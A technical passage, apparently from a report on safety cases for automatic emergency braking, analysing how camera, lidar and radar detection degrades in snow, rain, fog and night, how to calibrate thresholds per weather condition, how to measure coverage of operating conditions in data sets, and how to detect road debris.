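In heavy snow, adding the camera to the lidar improves detection by less than 3 points, while adding the radar improves it by about 11. The camera and lidar together look like the best pair in normal weather, but they lose 21 points in heavy snow.

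The radar's score rises from 40.7 to 56.5 in heavy snow. Snow can't improve a radar, so the snowy drives must have contained cars that were easier to detect, for instance because they were closer. The same difference between drives affects the other rows, so the lidar may lose more to snow than the table shows. The benchmark covers only cars, buses and trucks, so it doesn't support a claim that radar can take over pedestrian detection when snow disables the other two sensors.

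### Bad weather also raises the requirement

Rain and snow reduce grip, so the car needs more distance to stop. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), a car with a delay of 0.5 seconds travels 6.9 m before it brakes. Braking at 8 m/s² on a dry road, it needs another 12.1 m to stop, for a total of 19 m. Braking at 5 m/s² on a wet road, it needs another 19.3 m, for a total of 26 m. On the wet road, the system therefore has to detect the obstacle from 7 m farther away. The car covers that distance in about half a second, during which a camera that takes ten images a second takes five.

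In fog with a visibility of 50 m, a pedestrian keeps 32 percent of their contrast at 19 m and 21 percent at 26 m. If the fog has also wetted the road, the model must detect the pedestrian at the longer distance, with a third less contrast.

*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses friction coefficients of 0.8 for a dry road, 0.4 for a wet one and 0.2 for snow in its simulations. The car's maximum deceleration is the coefficient times gravitational acceleration, which gives 7.8, 3.9 and 2.0 m/s². The time to collision needed for a full stop is the stopping distance divided by the speed, or *t* + *v*/(2*a*). At 50 km/h on snow this is 4.04 seconds, so SMIRK's four-second gate would open slightly too late even at this moderate speed.

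If a developer set the gate for snow and used it everywhere, the car would brake on dry roads for many situations that resolve themselves within two seconds. The developer could instead have the car estimate the grip. Yang and colleagues simulated a hard stop behind a braking car. A controller that always assumed dry grip failed in half of its runs on snow because it steered and braked harder than the surface allowed and left the lane. A controller that judged the surface from the camera image succeeded in every run. However, its image model had trained on scenes from the same simulator, and real roads vary more than the three simulated surfaces.

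### Losses measured on real images

For *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), Mahin, Das and colleagues trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large American driving data set. Three were versions of YOLO, a family of fast detectors common in this research, and the others were Faster R-CNN and DETR. The team then tested all five, without further training, on real images from ACDC, a Swiss data set of bad driving conditions. Each detector's score is mAP50, the average precision averaged over four classes (cars, buses, trucks and people). A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least 0.5, measured as in SMIRK's tests.

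The table gives the relative drop from each detector's score on clear BDD100K images, as a range across the five detectors.

| Condition | Test images | All four classes | People | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 490 | 0–3% | 9–13% | 0–11% |
| Snow | 496 | 16–24% | 1–11% | 0–0.5% |
| Rain | 1,661 | 19–35% | 21–27% | 6–15% |
| Night | 487 | 50–63% | 35–49% | 22–34% |

Night is the worst condition in every column, with scores dropping by 50 to 63 percent. That range should be read with caution because the score gives each class equal weight, and the night images contain only 22 trucks and 57 buses, compared with 2,000 cars and 829 people. The score of YOLO11m, the best detector in daylight, drops by 54 percent at night across all four classes, but by 27 percent on cars and people alone.

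The small average loss in fog is also misleading, because all five detectors got worse at detecting people, while detection of buses appeared to improve in a sample of 23. Sezgin and colleagues found that dense fog seriously impaired a camera detector, so the label "fog" probably covers a wide range of visibility. A developer who claims that a system works in fog has to say how dense the fog was.

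Average precision covers all confidence thresholds, but a car's detector runs at only one, so the precision and recall that Mahin and colleagues also report are useful here. In clear daylight, YOLO11m found 55 percent of the labelled people, many of whom were probably small and distant. At night it found 36 percent. Its precision for people only fell from 75 to 74 percent, so darkness mainly caused the model to miss people and barely affected the reliability of the boxes it drew.

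The confidence scores did not reflect this. Mahin and colleagues calculated the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and the share of its boxes that are correct. For YOLO11m, this error was slightly lower at night (0.014) than in clear weather (0.021). The measure includes only the boxes that the model reports, so a person the model misses entirely does not affect the error.

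Some of the loss in these results may have nothing to do with rain or darkness, because the country, roads and camera changed along with the weather. Separating the causes would require clear-weather images from the same roads. The detectors were also trained without bad-weather images, which production models normally train on, so a carmaker's losses should be smaller. It is uncertain how much smaller, because the detector in Sezgin's hall missed the car despite having been trained on many night images.

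Published tests of glare are less common, and ACDC has no category for it. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) uses recordings from 25 combinations of route, weather and light, including direct sunlight. Results split this way come closer to meeting the requirements of a claim about condition cells than a single score for "adverse weather" does.

### Artificial weather

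Real images of bad weather are expensive to collect and label, so researchers often alter clear ones. The Common Corruptions, a standard set from 2019, has 15 filters, including snow, frost, fog, brightness, blur and several kinds of noise, but none for rain.

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) scored many models trained on clear images from Cityscapes, a data set of German streets, on both filtered Cityscapes images and real bad weather from ACDC. They then calculated how closely the two sets of scores moved together, where a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

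| Artificial condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 filters | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Based on squared correlations, models' scores on artificial snow account for about 75 percent of the variation in their scores in real snow. The figure is 12 percent for artificial fog and real fog, and 7 percent for the brightness filter and real night scenes. The frost filter, which lays a picture of ice over the image, predicted performance in real fog better than the fog filter did. The brightness filter predicts night performance poorly because it changes the whole image evenly and does not reproduce headlights, deep shadow and sensor noise. A companion benchmark, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), reports the same pattern.

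Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall correlation that researchers need not photograph real bad weather. That may be reasonable for choosing between models, but it doesn't hold for a safety case. A correlation shows whether the same models score best in real and artificial conditions, but not how much each model's score drops. If every model scored 30 points lower in real fog than in artificial fog, the correlation would still be 1. The models in this study performed segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, so the figures may differ for detectors that draw boxes.

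Methods that succeed on artificial fog can fail on real fog. A 2023 training method for fog and rain raised a detector's score from 23.4 to 42.3 on Foggy Cityscapes, a set of clear photographs with fog added using the Koschmieder model. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) reports no such benefit on real fog, where the method scored 20.4 against a comparison score of 21.4. Artificial corruptions are useful for finding weaknesses with little effort, but the miss rate in a safety claim has to come from real images.

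### A threshold for each kind of weather

A developer could lower the confidence threshold at night to detect pedestrians who score lower in the dark. Taylor and colleagues tested this with YOLOv8x, a large detector, without changing the model. They set its threshold by conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses labelled calibration images to set a limit on the expected error for new images.

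The developer first chooses a miss budget α, here 20 percent, and collects *n* calibration images from one condition, such as fog. For each candidate threshold τ, the developer finds the fraction of labelled objects that the model misses in each image and averages these fractions to get *R*(τ). Raising τ can only add misses. The method then selects the highest τ for which

*n*/(*n* + 1) × *R*(τ) + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

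The second term treats the next, unseen image as if the model will miss everything in it, to account for the limited sample size. With 128 images, the average miss fraction must be at most 19.4 percent to meet the 20 percent budget. With three images, no threshold can meet the budget, because the second term alone is 25 percent.

The method guarantees that the expected fraction of objects missed in a new image is at most α. This assumes exchangeability, meaning the new image could equally well have been one of the calibration images. A threshold calibrated in light fog therefore carries no such guarantee in dense fog. When the weather changes, the limit loosens by an amount that depends on how much the new images differ from the calibration images, and nobody can measure that amount during a drive. The guarantee is also weak for any single pedestrian because it averages over images and object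 classes. A model can miss everyone in one image out of five and still meet the limit.

Under these assumptions, the method worked. On DAWN, a set of about 1,000 real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand, using a separate threshold for each condition kept the miss rate on held-out images between 18.8 and 19.4 percent, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. A single threshold for all four conditions missed 25.1 percent of objects in fog. On BDD100K, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28 to 36 percent of objects at night. Night thresholds reduced this to 20 percent or less, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

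There are so many false alarms because the model never detects some objects. Between 11 and 18 percent of objects had no matching box even at the lowest confidence threshold, 0.001. Where the model misses 18 percent at any threshold, a 20 percent limit on missed objects leaves room to miss only 2 percent more. The threshold then has to be low enough to keep almost every low-confidence detection of a real object, which also lets in a great many background boxes with equally low scores. A 10 percent limit could not be met, however many false alarms were allowed.

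Taylor and colleagues therefore propose that the developer directly choose λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. If a box has probability *p* of being real, keeping it adds 1 − *p* false alarms on average, and dropping it adds *p* misses, which are equivalent to λ*p* false alarms. The system should therefore keep the box when *p* is at least 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 10, it keeps every box that is at least 9.1 percent likely to be real. The probabilities were less reliable in fog, where 17 percent of the boxes near that threshold were real. With λ fixed, using a separate threshold for each kind of weather changed the weighted sum of false alarms and misses by no more than 3 percent in either direction.

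The per-weather version also requires identifying the weather while driving, and the team's camera-based estimators could not reliably recognise fog. The work is at an early stage, and the miss guarantee for the λ method is only planned.

### False alarms per image and false braking per kilometre

At 50 km/h, a camera that takes ten images a second takes 720 per kilometre. At 117 false alarms per image, there would be about 84,000 per kilometre, and at 1.6 per image there would still be more than 1,100. No car brakes that often, because most of these false alarms lie outside the car's path or fail the time-to-collision, tracking or radar checks.

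The false-alarm rate per image can't be converted into a rate of false braking, because these filters remove scattered errors but let persistent ones through. A model that produces only one false alarm per 1,000 images could still make the car brake at every bridge of one type, if all its false alarms come from the shadow those bridges cast across the lane. Another model might produce a hundred scattered false boxes per image that vanish in the next image and never cause braking.

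A high false-alarm rate can still do harm, because false boxes may push a real pedestrian out of the tracker's limited memory. The later filters also have to be stricter, which can remove the faint detections that the lower threshold was meant to recover. To measure false braking, the developer has to run the complete software over continuous driving in each condition and count the braking commands per kilometre. Data sets of separate still images, such as DAWN, can't provide that figure because they don't record distance driven.

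## Measuring whether the data cover the conditions

Mahin and colleagues sorted their bad-weather images into fog, snow, rain and night. With those four labels they could show that night was the worst condition for a camera detector, but the labels are too coarse for a safety case, which has to support a claim in every condition cell. The developer needs to list the cells and count the data in each.

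### From "rain at night" to a list of cells

Developers can start from a published taxonomy of operating conditions. The international one is ISO 34503, which ISO (2023) wrote mainly for cars that drive themselves for at least part of a journey, so an AEB developer has to adapt it. An older British one, BSI's *PAS 1883:2020* (2020), sorts conditions into scenery (roads, buildings and other fixed things), environmental conditions, and dynamic elements such as traffic. It suggests numerical ranges for some of the environmental conditions:

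| Factor | Ranges |
|---|---|
| Rain | Light: below 2.5 mm/h; moderate: 2.5–7.6; heavy: 7.6–50; violent: 50–100; cloudburst: above 100 |
| Snow | Light: visibility above 1 km; moderate: 0.5–1 km; heavy: below 0.5 km |
| Fog | Visibility in metres, with no set ranges |
| Light | Day: above 2,000 lux; night: below 1 lux; low ambient light: anything between |
| Road surface | Icy, snow-covered, wet, standing water, flooded, contaminated (leaves, oil, mud or rocks), mirage |

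Stating rainfall rates in numbers prevents misunderstandings, because people use words such as "light" and "heavy" differently. Sezgin and colleagues called 16 mm/h "light rain" in their test hall, but on this scale it is heavy, and their "heavy rain" of 98 mm/h is violent. If a developer names only a broad condition, BSI requires the developer to comply with everything listed under it, so on a strict reading, a claim that a system "works in rain" includes cloudbursts.

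The suggested ranges don't all suit a braking system. Street lamps typically light the road to around 10 lux, so a lit street at midnight falls into the same range as dusk, and only unlit roads count as night. Rain classed as heavy can vary more than sixfold in intensity. BSI allows developers to choose other ranges. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 requires well-defined coverage but leaves the boundaries to other standards or to expert judgement. A sensible boundary is the point where the system's performance changes, which the developer may only discover by testing.

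The rain rate also needs a stated averaging time and area. Rain varies over seconds and over tens of metres, so the rate at the car can be far above the district average from weather radar.

Once each factor has a short list of values, the developer can list the combinations of values, or condition cells. The claim can differ between cells. BSI gives the example of a system with a top speed of 70 mph in dry weather and 40 mph in rain. An AEB developer could similarly limit the claimed speed according to the conditions.

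### Four criteria for the data

Ashmore and colleagues (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, set out four criteria for data in safety-related machine learning, and SMIRK's developers organised their data requirements around them. For rain at night, the criteria might lead to demands like these:

| Criterion | Meaning | Rain at night |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The data match the intended use | Images from the production camera in its production position, behind a wet windscreen with the wipers running |
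| Complete | The data spread across all the conditions in the claim | Every claimed rain intensity on lit and unlit roads, with every listed type of pedestrian at every distance |
| Balanced | No class or feature is too scarce in comparison with the others | Enough people as well as cars, and enough empty wet roads with reflections |
| Accurate | Measurements and labels are correct | Correct boxes around people who are barely visible, and a measured rain rate and light level |

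Complete data cover equipment faults as well as weather. Ashmore and colleagues class a fly on the lens as an operating condition and a cracked lens as a failure. By the same reasoning, drops on the windscreen count as weather and a broken wiper as a failure. Developers will probably have to create many of the failure images artificially, because driving with broken equipment is costly and dangerous.

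To balance a dataset, developers must decide what it should resemble. Borg and colleagues compared the people in SMIRK's data with Swedish statistics. Men over 19 make up 39 percent of the population and 31 percent of the people in pedestrian accidents, but 57 percent of those killed. The team designed its data to resemble the fatal accidents, then raised the share of women for fairness, which left men at 50 percent. Developers face the same choice with light and weather, because ordinary driving includes very little rain at night but most pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

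Ashmore and colleagues consider an imbalance easy to detect, but they list its effect on the model as an unsolved problem, along with measuring completeness across the operating conditions. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives a simple example of incomplete data, a set without night images for a system meant to work at night. Gaps in combinations of conditions are harder to notice than a missing condition like this one.

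### Counting values, pairs and triples

The usual measure comes from software testing. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the *t*-way coverage of a data set *D* as

*CC*ₜ(*D*) = |*D*ₜ| / |*U*ₜ|

Here *U*ₜ is the set of all valid combinations of *t* values from different factors, *D*ₜ is the set of those that appear in the data, and the bars mean "the number of". With *t* = 1, the formula gives the share of single values, such as "heavy rain", that appear in the data. With *t* = 2 it gives the share of pairs, such as "heavy rain, unlit road", and with *t* = 3 the share of triples.

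SMIRK's six factors for pedestrian tests gave 2,430 combinations in daylight. If the developer adds five weather states (clear, moderate rain, heavy rain, fog, snow) and four light levels (day, dusk, lit road at night, unlit road at night), the number of combinations rises to 2,430 × 5 × 4 = 48,600. The table shows how many combinations of each size the eight factors produce and the smallest number of tests that could include them all.

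| Combinations | Number | Tests needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 32 | 6 |
| Pairs | 443 | 30 |
| Triples | 3,466 | 150 |
| All eight factors (condition cells) | 48,600 | 48,600 |

Covering every pair of conditions takes at least 30 tests, because six human figures and five weather states make 30 pairs and each test includes only one of those pairs. In practice, it usually takes a few more.

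Suppose the developer covers every pair in 40 tests. As with SMIRK's pairwise selection, this does not guarantee that any particular triple is tested, such as a child in heavy rain on an unlit road. Six figures, five weather conditions and four light conditions form 120 triples, and 40 tests can include at most 40 of them. The set therefore misses at least two-thirds of the triples despite its 100 percent pairwise coverage.

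The argument for testing only small combinations comes from ordinary software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which tests of two- to four-way combinations found more than 90 percent of failures. It also recommends the method for learned detectors, which may be sensitive to particular combinations of object properties. Four-way coverage would take at least 600 tests in this example.

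Another problem with applying the 90 percent figure to a learned model is that testing each combination once may not be enough, as Cody and colleagues point out. Ordinary code that fails on a combination often fails on it every time, so one test may be enough, but a learned detector may find one child in dark rain and miss the next because of the colour of a coat. A detector that misses 20 percent of pedestrians in a given combination has an 80 percent chance of passing a single test of it.

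The developer therefore also has to count the samples in each cell. A verification set with 1,848 pedestrian scenarios, as many as SMIRK's, would reach only 3.8 percent of the 48,600 cells even if every scenario fell in a different cell. Collecting more data at random fills the common cells first. If one encounter in 1,000 happens in heavy rain on an unlit road and one pedestrian in ten is a child, 100,000 random encounters will include about ten with a child in those conditions, and those ten will be divided among different distances, speeds and directions. The average number of samples per cell does not show this shortage, so the developer should report the cells with the fewest samples.

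Filling rare cells on purpose changes the proportions of the data, so a dataset that matched real operation no longer does once its gaps are filled. Adding data to restore the match can't remove a combination that is already present. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), an aviation study, nevertheless checks the distribution first and looks for missing combinations second, on the grounds that data added for the first check would invalidate the second. A developer can avoid the conflict by measuring the miss rate *m*ₖ separately in each cell *k*. The overall miss rate on the road is then the sum of *w*ₖ × *m*ₖ, where *w*ₖ is the share of real encounters that fall in cell *k*, however many test images each cell contains.

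### Distance inside the model

Counting cells requires someone to have listed the factors. Another measure uses the model itself. Each layer of a neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, called activations, and images that the model treats as similar tend to have similar lists. Write φ(*x*) for the activations of image *x* in one chosen layer. The distance from a new image to its nearest training image is

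*d*(*x*) = min ‖φ(*x*) − φ(*x*ᵢ)‖

where the minimum is over all training images *x*ᵢ and the double bars mean ordinary straight-line distance. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a measure of this kind. A developer could calculate *d* for recordings from new drives and inspect the most distant ones, which might reveal snow on a windscreen or an unfamiliar kind of road lighting that was missing from the list.

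A small distance is less informative. A model that can't detect a person in dark clothes on an unlit road may produce nearly the same activations as for an empty road. If the training data contain plenty of empty dark roads, *d* will be small even though the model misses the pedestrian. The distance also has no physical unit, so the developer can only choose a limit by comparing distances with the model's actual errors.

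### Coverage of training data and of verification data

An empty cell has different consequences in the training data and the verification data. A model trained without images of children in dark rain may still detect them, because it has learned from images of children in daylight and adults in dark rain, and the developer can test whether it does. But if the verification data contain no images of children in dark rain, the developer has no direct evidence of how the model performs in that cell, however many such images it was trained on.

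Cody and colleagues use a second formula to compare the two sets. With *T* for the test data and *S* for the training data, the share of test combinations that never appear in training is

*SDCC*ₜ(*T*, *S*) = |*T*ₜ \ *S*ₜ| / |*T*ₜ|

where *T*ₜ \ *S*ₜ means the combinations in *T* that are missing from *S*. Suppose the training data show adults at night in rain and children on dry days, and the test data show children at night in rain. Every single value in the test occurs in training. The test contains three pairs: child and night, child and rain, night and rain. Only the last occurs in training, so the result is 2/3.

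The result ranges from 0, when the training data include every pair in the test, to 1, when they include none. A developer should want 0 for the conditions the claim covers. The individual people, streets and drives should still differ between the training and test sets, as the human figures did in SMIRK's sets.

### How a filled cell can mislead

Near-duplicate images are the most common reason to distrust a large image count. A camera that takes ten images a second records 40 during a four-second approach, so a cell with 400 images might contain ten approaches, or one pedestrian filmed for 40 seconds from a stationary car. When Borg and colleagues split SMIRK's development data into training and validation parts, they kept all images from one sequence together. Counting requires the same caution, so it is more useful to count the encounters, people, places and separate drives in each cell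 than the images.

Where the images were taken matters particularly at night. The cell "lit road at night" may be full of images from one city with evenly spaced white lamps, and the model may do worse under orange lamps or where the lamps have long dark gaps between them. BSI lists artificial light as a factor, giving street lights and oncoming headlamps as examples, but doesn't divide it further, so the developer has to add lamp colour and spacing, or at least require images from several cities.

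The samples in a cell can also cover only part of its range. All the "heavy rain" images may come from rain of 8 to 12 mm/h, with none between 12 and 50 mm/h. Ashmore and colleagues recommend searching for large regions of the input space that contain no samples. For rain at night, one such region might be everything above 20 mm/h at distances beyond 40 m. Finding it requires the measured rain rate for each image, because the label "heavy rain" is too coarse.

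Dark images make labelling errors more likely, and these errors can make a model look better than it is. Suppose 100 pedestrians appear in a set of night images, and annotators working from the same images label only 80. The model detects 72 of those 80 and 4 of the 20 without labels. The measured miss rate is 10 percent, but the true rate is 24 percent. The detections of the four unlabelled pedestrians also count as false alarms. If annotators make the same mistakes in the training data, the model learns to treat faint human outlines as background.

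Developers can reduce these errors by using lidar, or by labelling the person in a later image, when the car is closer, and tracing the position back to the earlier image. Labellers can still disagree in good light. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of a person walking astride a bicycle, who could be labelled a pedestrian or a cyclist, and they list detecting and resolving such discrepancies as an open problem.

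Factors that nobody listed are the hardest to deal with, and ISO accepts that no practical definition of an ODD will include everything that occurs on the road. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two types of coverage that de Gelder and colleagues proposed. Type I is the share of the ODD that the recorded data cover, and Type II is the share of the driving data that the listed categories cover. Type II coverage would fall if the recordings contained hail and the list of weather states didn't. It would not reveal a missing factor such as umbrellas, because a person with an umbrella still fits a cell for rain, night and adult pedestrian. The developer is more likely to notice umbrellas by looking for what the missed detections in that cell have in common.

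### What public data sets contain

Public driving data sets are rarely detailed enough to count cells this finely. *Towards Safer Cities* (Kroth, Martinez and Peters, 2026) found that data sets seldom record exact environmental conditions and at best describe them generally. The sizes below come from that review, Taylor and colleagues, and the test by Mahin and colleagues.

| Data set | Size | Weather and light |
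|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore | Several times of day and kinds of weather |
| NVIDIA Physical AI | 300,000 scenes, about 1,700 hours, from Europe and the US | Varied weather and light |
| ACDC, images used by Mahin and colleagues | 3,134 images | Rain 1,661; snow 496; fog 490; night 487 |
| DAWN | 1,027 images | Fog, rain, snow and sand |
| Foggy Driving | 101 images | Fog |

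The large datasets describe the weather in general terms, while those with a specific label for each image are small. DAWN has fewer images than SMIRK had combinations in clear daylight alone. In the ACDC test, each image counted towards only one condition, so the figures don't indicate how many of the 1,661 rain images or 487 night images show rain at night.

The NVIDIA set is by far the largest of these, but its object classes were not available when Kroth and colleagues wrote. Without pedestrian labels, a developer can search its images for unusual conditions but can't calculate a miss rate for pedestrians.

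Kroth and colleagues suggest recovering some of the missing information from the time and place of each recording. OpenStreetMap, a map maintained by volunteers, can supply the type of road, and the weather archive Open-Meteo can supply an estimate of the rain. That estimate comes from meteorological models, so it may not match the conditions at the car. The archive could help a developer find drives that probably include rain at night, but someone would still have to check the images.

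The same services can help to plan new recordings. Kroth and colleagues propose that the developer compare the intended ODD with the existing data, choose places and times likely to fill the gaps, record there, and repeat the comparison. Roads are easy to plan for because their locations are fixed and mapped, but weather can be planned for only partly. A team can drive on a night when rain is forecast, but it can't arrange for a child to cross an unlit road in rain of 30 mm/h, and trying this in traffic would be unethical.

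### Filling gaps with artificial images

Developers can also create the missing images by rendering a whole scene in a simulator, adding fog or rain to a clear photograph, or training a generative model to produce new pictures. Adding weather to a photograph has an advantage over recording real weather, because the labels from the clear original still show where every person is, including people an annotator would miss in fog.

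It is less certain whether such images improve detection in real weather. Taylor and colleagues summarise a 2018 experiment by Sakaridis and colleagues, who added fog to clear photographs of German streets and trained a detector further on the foggy versions. Its average precision for cars in real fog rose from 30.5 to 35.3. The gain is useful, but it was measured on only 33 real images, so detecting or missing a few cars could have changed it noticeably.

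In a 2022 experiment from the same summary, Liu and colleagues tested detectors on RTTS, a set of real hazy photographs. The baseline detector, YOLOv3, had a mean average precision of 28.8. It reached 30.8 when trained on the same images as the team's new method, including some with artificial fog. The new method, which adds a small network that adjusts haze, colour and sharpness before detection, reached 37.1. About 2 points of the 8-point improvement therefore came from the training images, and the rest came from the added network.

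Both experiments concern fog or haze, and one formula can describe the physics of fog. Rain at night involves headlamp reflections, drops on the glass and sensor noise, so there is less reason to expect artificial images of it to be realistic.

Generated images have another weakness when the gap is severe, because a generative model learns from existing images. If the developer has only 50 real images of pedestrians in dark rain, from two streets, the model may produce 50,000 variations on the same few people and lamps. The count in the cell would rise a thousandfold, but the variety may hardly change. Ashmore and colleagues list demonstrating that synthetic data suit the operating conditions as another open challenge.

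To show that artificial images help, a developer could train one model on the real data and another on the real data plus the artificial images, then test both on the same real images from the relevant cell of the coverage table. The comparison should include clear daylight, where the second model might perform worse. A third model, trained on the real data plus a modest number of extra real images, would show whether another week of night driving would have helped more. Any coverage table should list artificial images in a separate column, because they can fill a training cell but cannot establish the miss rate on real roads.

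### Does coverage predict safety?

Researchers disagree about whether higher coverage means a model is more reliable or a test is better at finding errors, partly because they use "coverage" for two different things. The coverage described so far concerns conditions in the world. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's artificial neurons that at least one test image activates. It is adapted from the practice of checking which lines of a program a test has run. More elaborate versions divide each neuron's range of values into sections and count how many the test images reach.

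The evidence against neuron coverage is fairly consistent. The 2019 study of robustness found only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several versions of the measure, including some based on distance from the training data, with the number of faults that sets of test images revealed, and concluded that they were not a good indicator of fault detection. A survey, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), reports more mixed results. One version rises as the test includes more classes of object, particularly when there are few classes, but the measures do not reliably reflect both the variety of the test and its ability to find errors.

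*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) criticises one of these comparisons, which ranked coverage measures by whether they gave higher values to more diverse test sets. A test set made up mostly of corner cases can be very diverse but omit many ordinary cases, so a low coverage value for it might be correct.

The main positive evidence for coverage of conditions comes from Cody and colleagues, who set out to refute the claim that coverage is unrelated to error on natural images. They trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and the image's position in a similarity map learned by a separate network. An image counted as covered if every pair of its factor values also occurred together in at least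 one upright digit.

| Rotation | Accuracy, covered images | Accuracy, uncovered images | Test pairs missing from upright digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% | 7% |
| 30° | 76% | 51% | 5% |
| 45° | 49% | 18% | 10% |
| 60° | 31% | 10% | 7% |
| 75° | 24% | 9% | 7% |
| 90° | 21% | 9% | 9% |

At every angle, the network did much worse on uncovered images, so missing combinations did help to identify difficult images. But accuracy on the covered images also fell, from 96 to 21 percent, although every pair of values in them was familiar. The last column, which a developer would naturally calculate before release, barely changed as accuracy fell. Cody and colleagues based their correlation on the reverse comparison, the share of pairs from the upright digits that were missing from the rotated ones. That share rose from 4 to 28 percent.

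Their result also depended on the fourth factor. In initial experiments without it, they found no correlation between coverage and error, because rotating a digit hardly changes its ink or its closed loop. Similarly, if the factors for a pedestrian detector included clothing, age and walking speed but not light level, the data could cover every combination and still contain no night images.

*Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) tries to reduce this dependence on the choice of factors by learning a measure of similarity from data, and reports that coverage then predicts classification errors better. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites an earlier finding that a data set with greater coverage produced a better model. Both results support the idea that varied data help, but how much they would help a pedestrian detector in rain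 is unknown.

A coverage percentage therefore can't be used as a miss rate, and a developer who raises coverage from 90 to 95 percent can't claim to have removed any particular share of the risk. Counting cells is useful even without a correlation between coverage and miss rate, because it shows an assessor which conditions are missing from the data. *SCOUT* (2025) notes that exposing a system to every possible event is usually impractical, so every developer leaves some conditions out. If the verification data contain no child in heavy rain on an unlit road, the developer has no measured miss rate for that cell and must either collect encounters or find another argument for the claim.

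## Debris and objects the model was not trained to name

A developer who lacks images of children in dark rain knows what to collect, but no one can list all the debris that might end up on a road. A lorry may drop a ladder, a mattress or something that no data set has ever shown on a road. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, cite estimates from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research body, that road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes, 10,000 injuries and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014.

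Nekrasov and colleagues consider it impractical to give every kind of object its own label. Data sets often group the remaining objects into a class such as "other object" and exclude that class from the benchmark, so a model's published score may not cover debris.

### What a fixed-class model does with a ladder

A fixed-class model can only output the classes its developers chose before training. For each region of an image, it computes a raw score *z*ᵢ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

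*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ) / Σ e^(*z*ⱼ), summed over all classes *j*

The probabilities always add up to 1, so they reflect only how the classes compare. With three classes, raw scores of 12, 8 and 8 give the first class a probability of 96 percent, and so do scores of 2, −2 and −2. A ladder that matches every class badly can therefore be labeled "car" with high probability if it matches the other classes even worse.

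Detectors can usually also classify a region as background, meaning that it contains none of the objects they were trained to name. If the training images contain tyres and ladders that nobody labelled, training penalises the model for drawing boxes around them, so it learns to treat them as background.

A wrong label is not always dangerous. Nekrasov and colleagues show a chair on the road that a lidar model labelled "other vehicle" with high certainty, and they report that large objects are often labelled as vehicles or pedestrians. A car would probably still brake for that chair. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows an armchair that a fixed-class model labelled "road", and a car relying on that label would drive into it. A debris test should therefore check whether the system reports something solid in the right place,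 whatever label it gives the object.

### Stationary objects and radar

Radar can detect objects without classifying them and measures closing speed very well, but many car radars measure height poorly or not at all. When a car is travelling at 100 km/h, everything stationary straight ahead closes at 100 km/h, including signs, bridges and metal covers in the road. Radar can distinguish a slower-moving car from these objects by its speed, but not a dropped gearbox. Without height information, it also can't easily distinguish an overpass from a lorry stalled beneath it.

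Developers have often written the software to discount radar returns from stationary objects unless the camera confirms a vehicle or pedestrian. The radar software then discounts a ladder in the road, and the camera model has no class for it.

A recall of Paccar trucks shows what can happen when a system responds too readily to stationary radar returns. According to Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*, the radar software in more than 6,000 model-year 2027 trucks may fail to save its settings. It then operates as if the radar were mounted farther to the left than it is, and may treat stationary or slow objects in the left lane as relevant vehicles. Paccar had eight reports and no injuries, and estimated that 0.1 percent of the trucks have the defect. Unlike most failures in this section, this one is a malfunction as ISO 26262 defines the term.

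### Finding obstacles by their geometry

The oldest alternative looks for anything that sticks up from the road. Two cameras side by side record the same point at slightly different horizontal positions. This shift, called the disparity, is

δ = *f* × *B* / *Z*

where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* the distance between the cameras and *Z* the distance to the point.

In *Lost and Found*, Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) used this geometry to detect lost cargo. Their method takes a small patch of the left image and fits two flat surfaces to it, one roughly horizontal, like a road, and one roughly upright, like the side of a box. For each surface, it predicts what the right camera should have recorded and compares the prediction with the real image. If the upright surface fits better by more than a set margin, the patch counts as an obstacle. The software then groups neighbouring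 obstacle patches into upright boxes. The method needs no object classes and no model of the whole road, but it skips patches with too little texture to compare.

Their cameras had a focal length of 2,300 pixels and stood 21 cm apart, which gives these values:

| Distance | Disparity | Height of a 5 cm object | Height of a 30 cm object | Distance error per pixel of disparity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
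| 20 m | 24 pixels | 5.8 pixels | 35 pixels | 0.8 m |
| 50 m | 9.7 pixels | 2.3 pixels | 14 pixels | 5 m |
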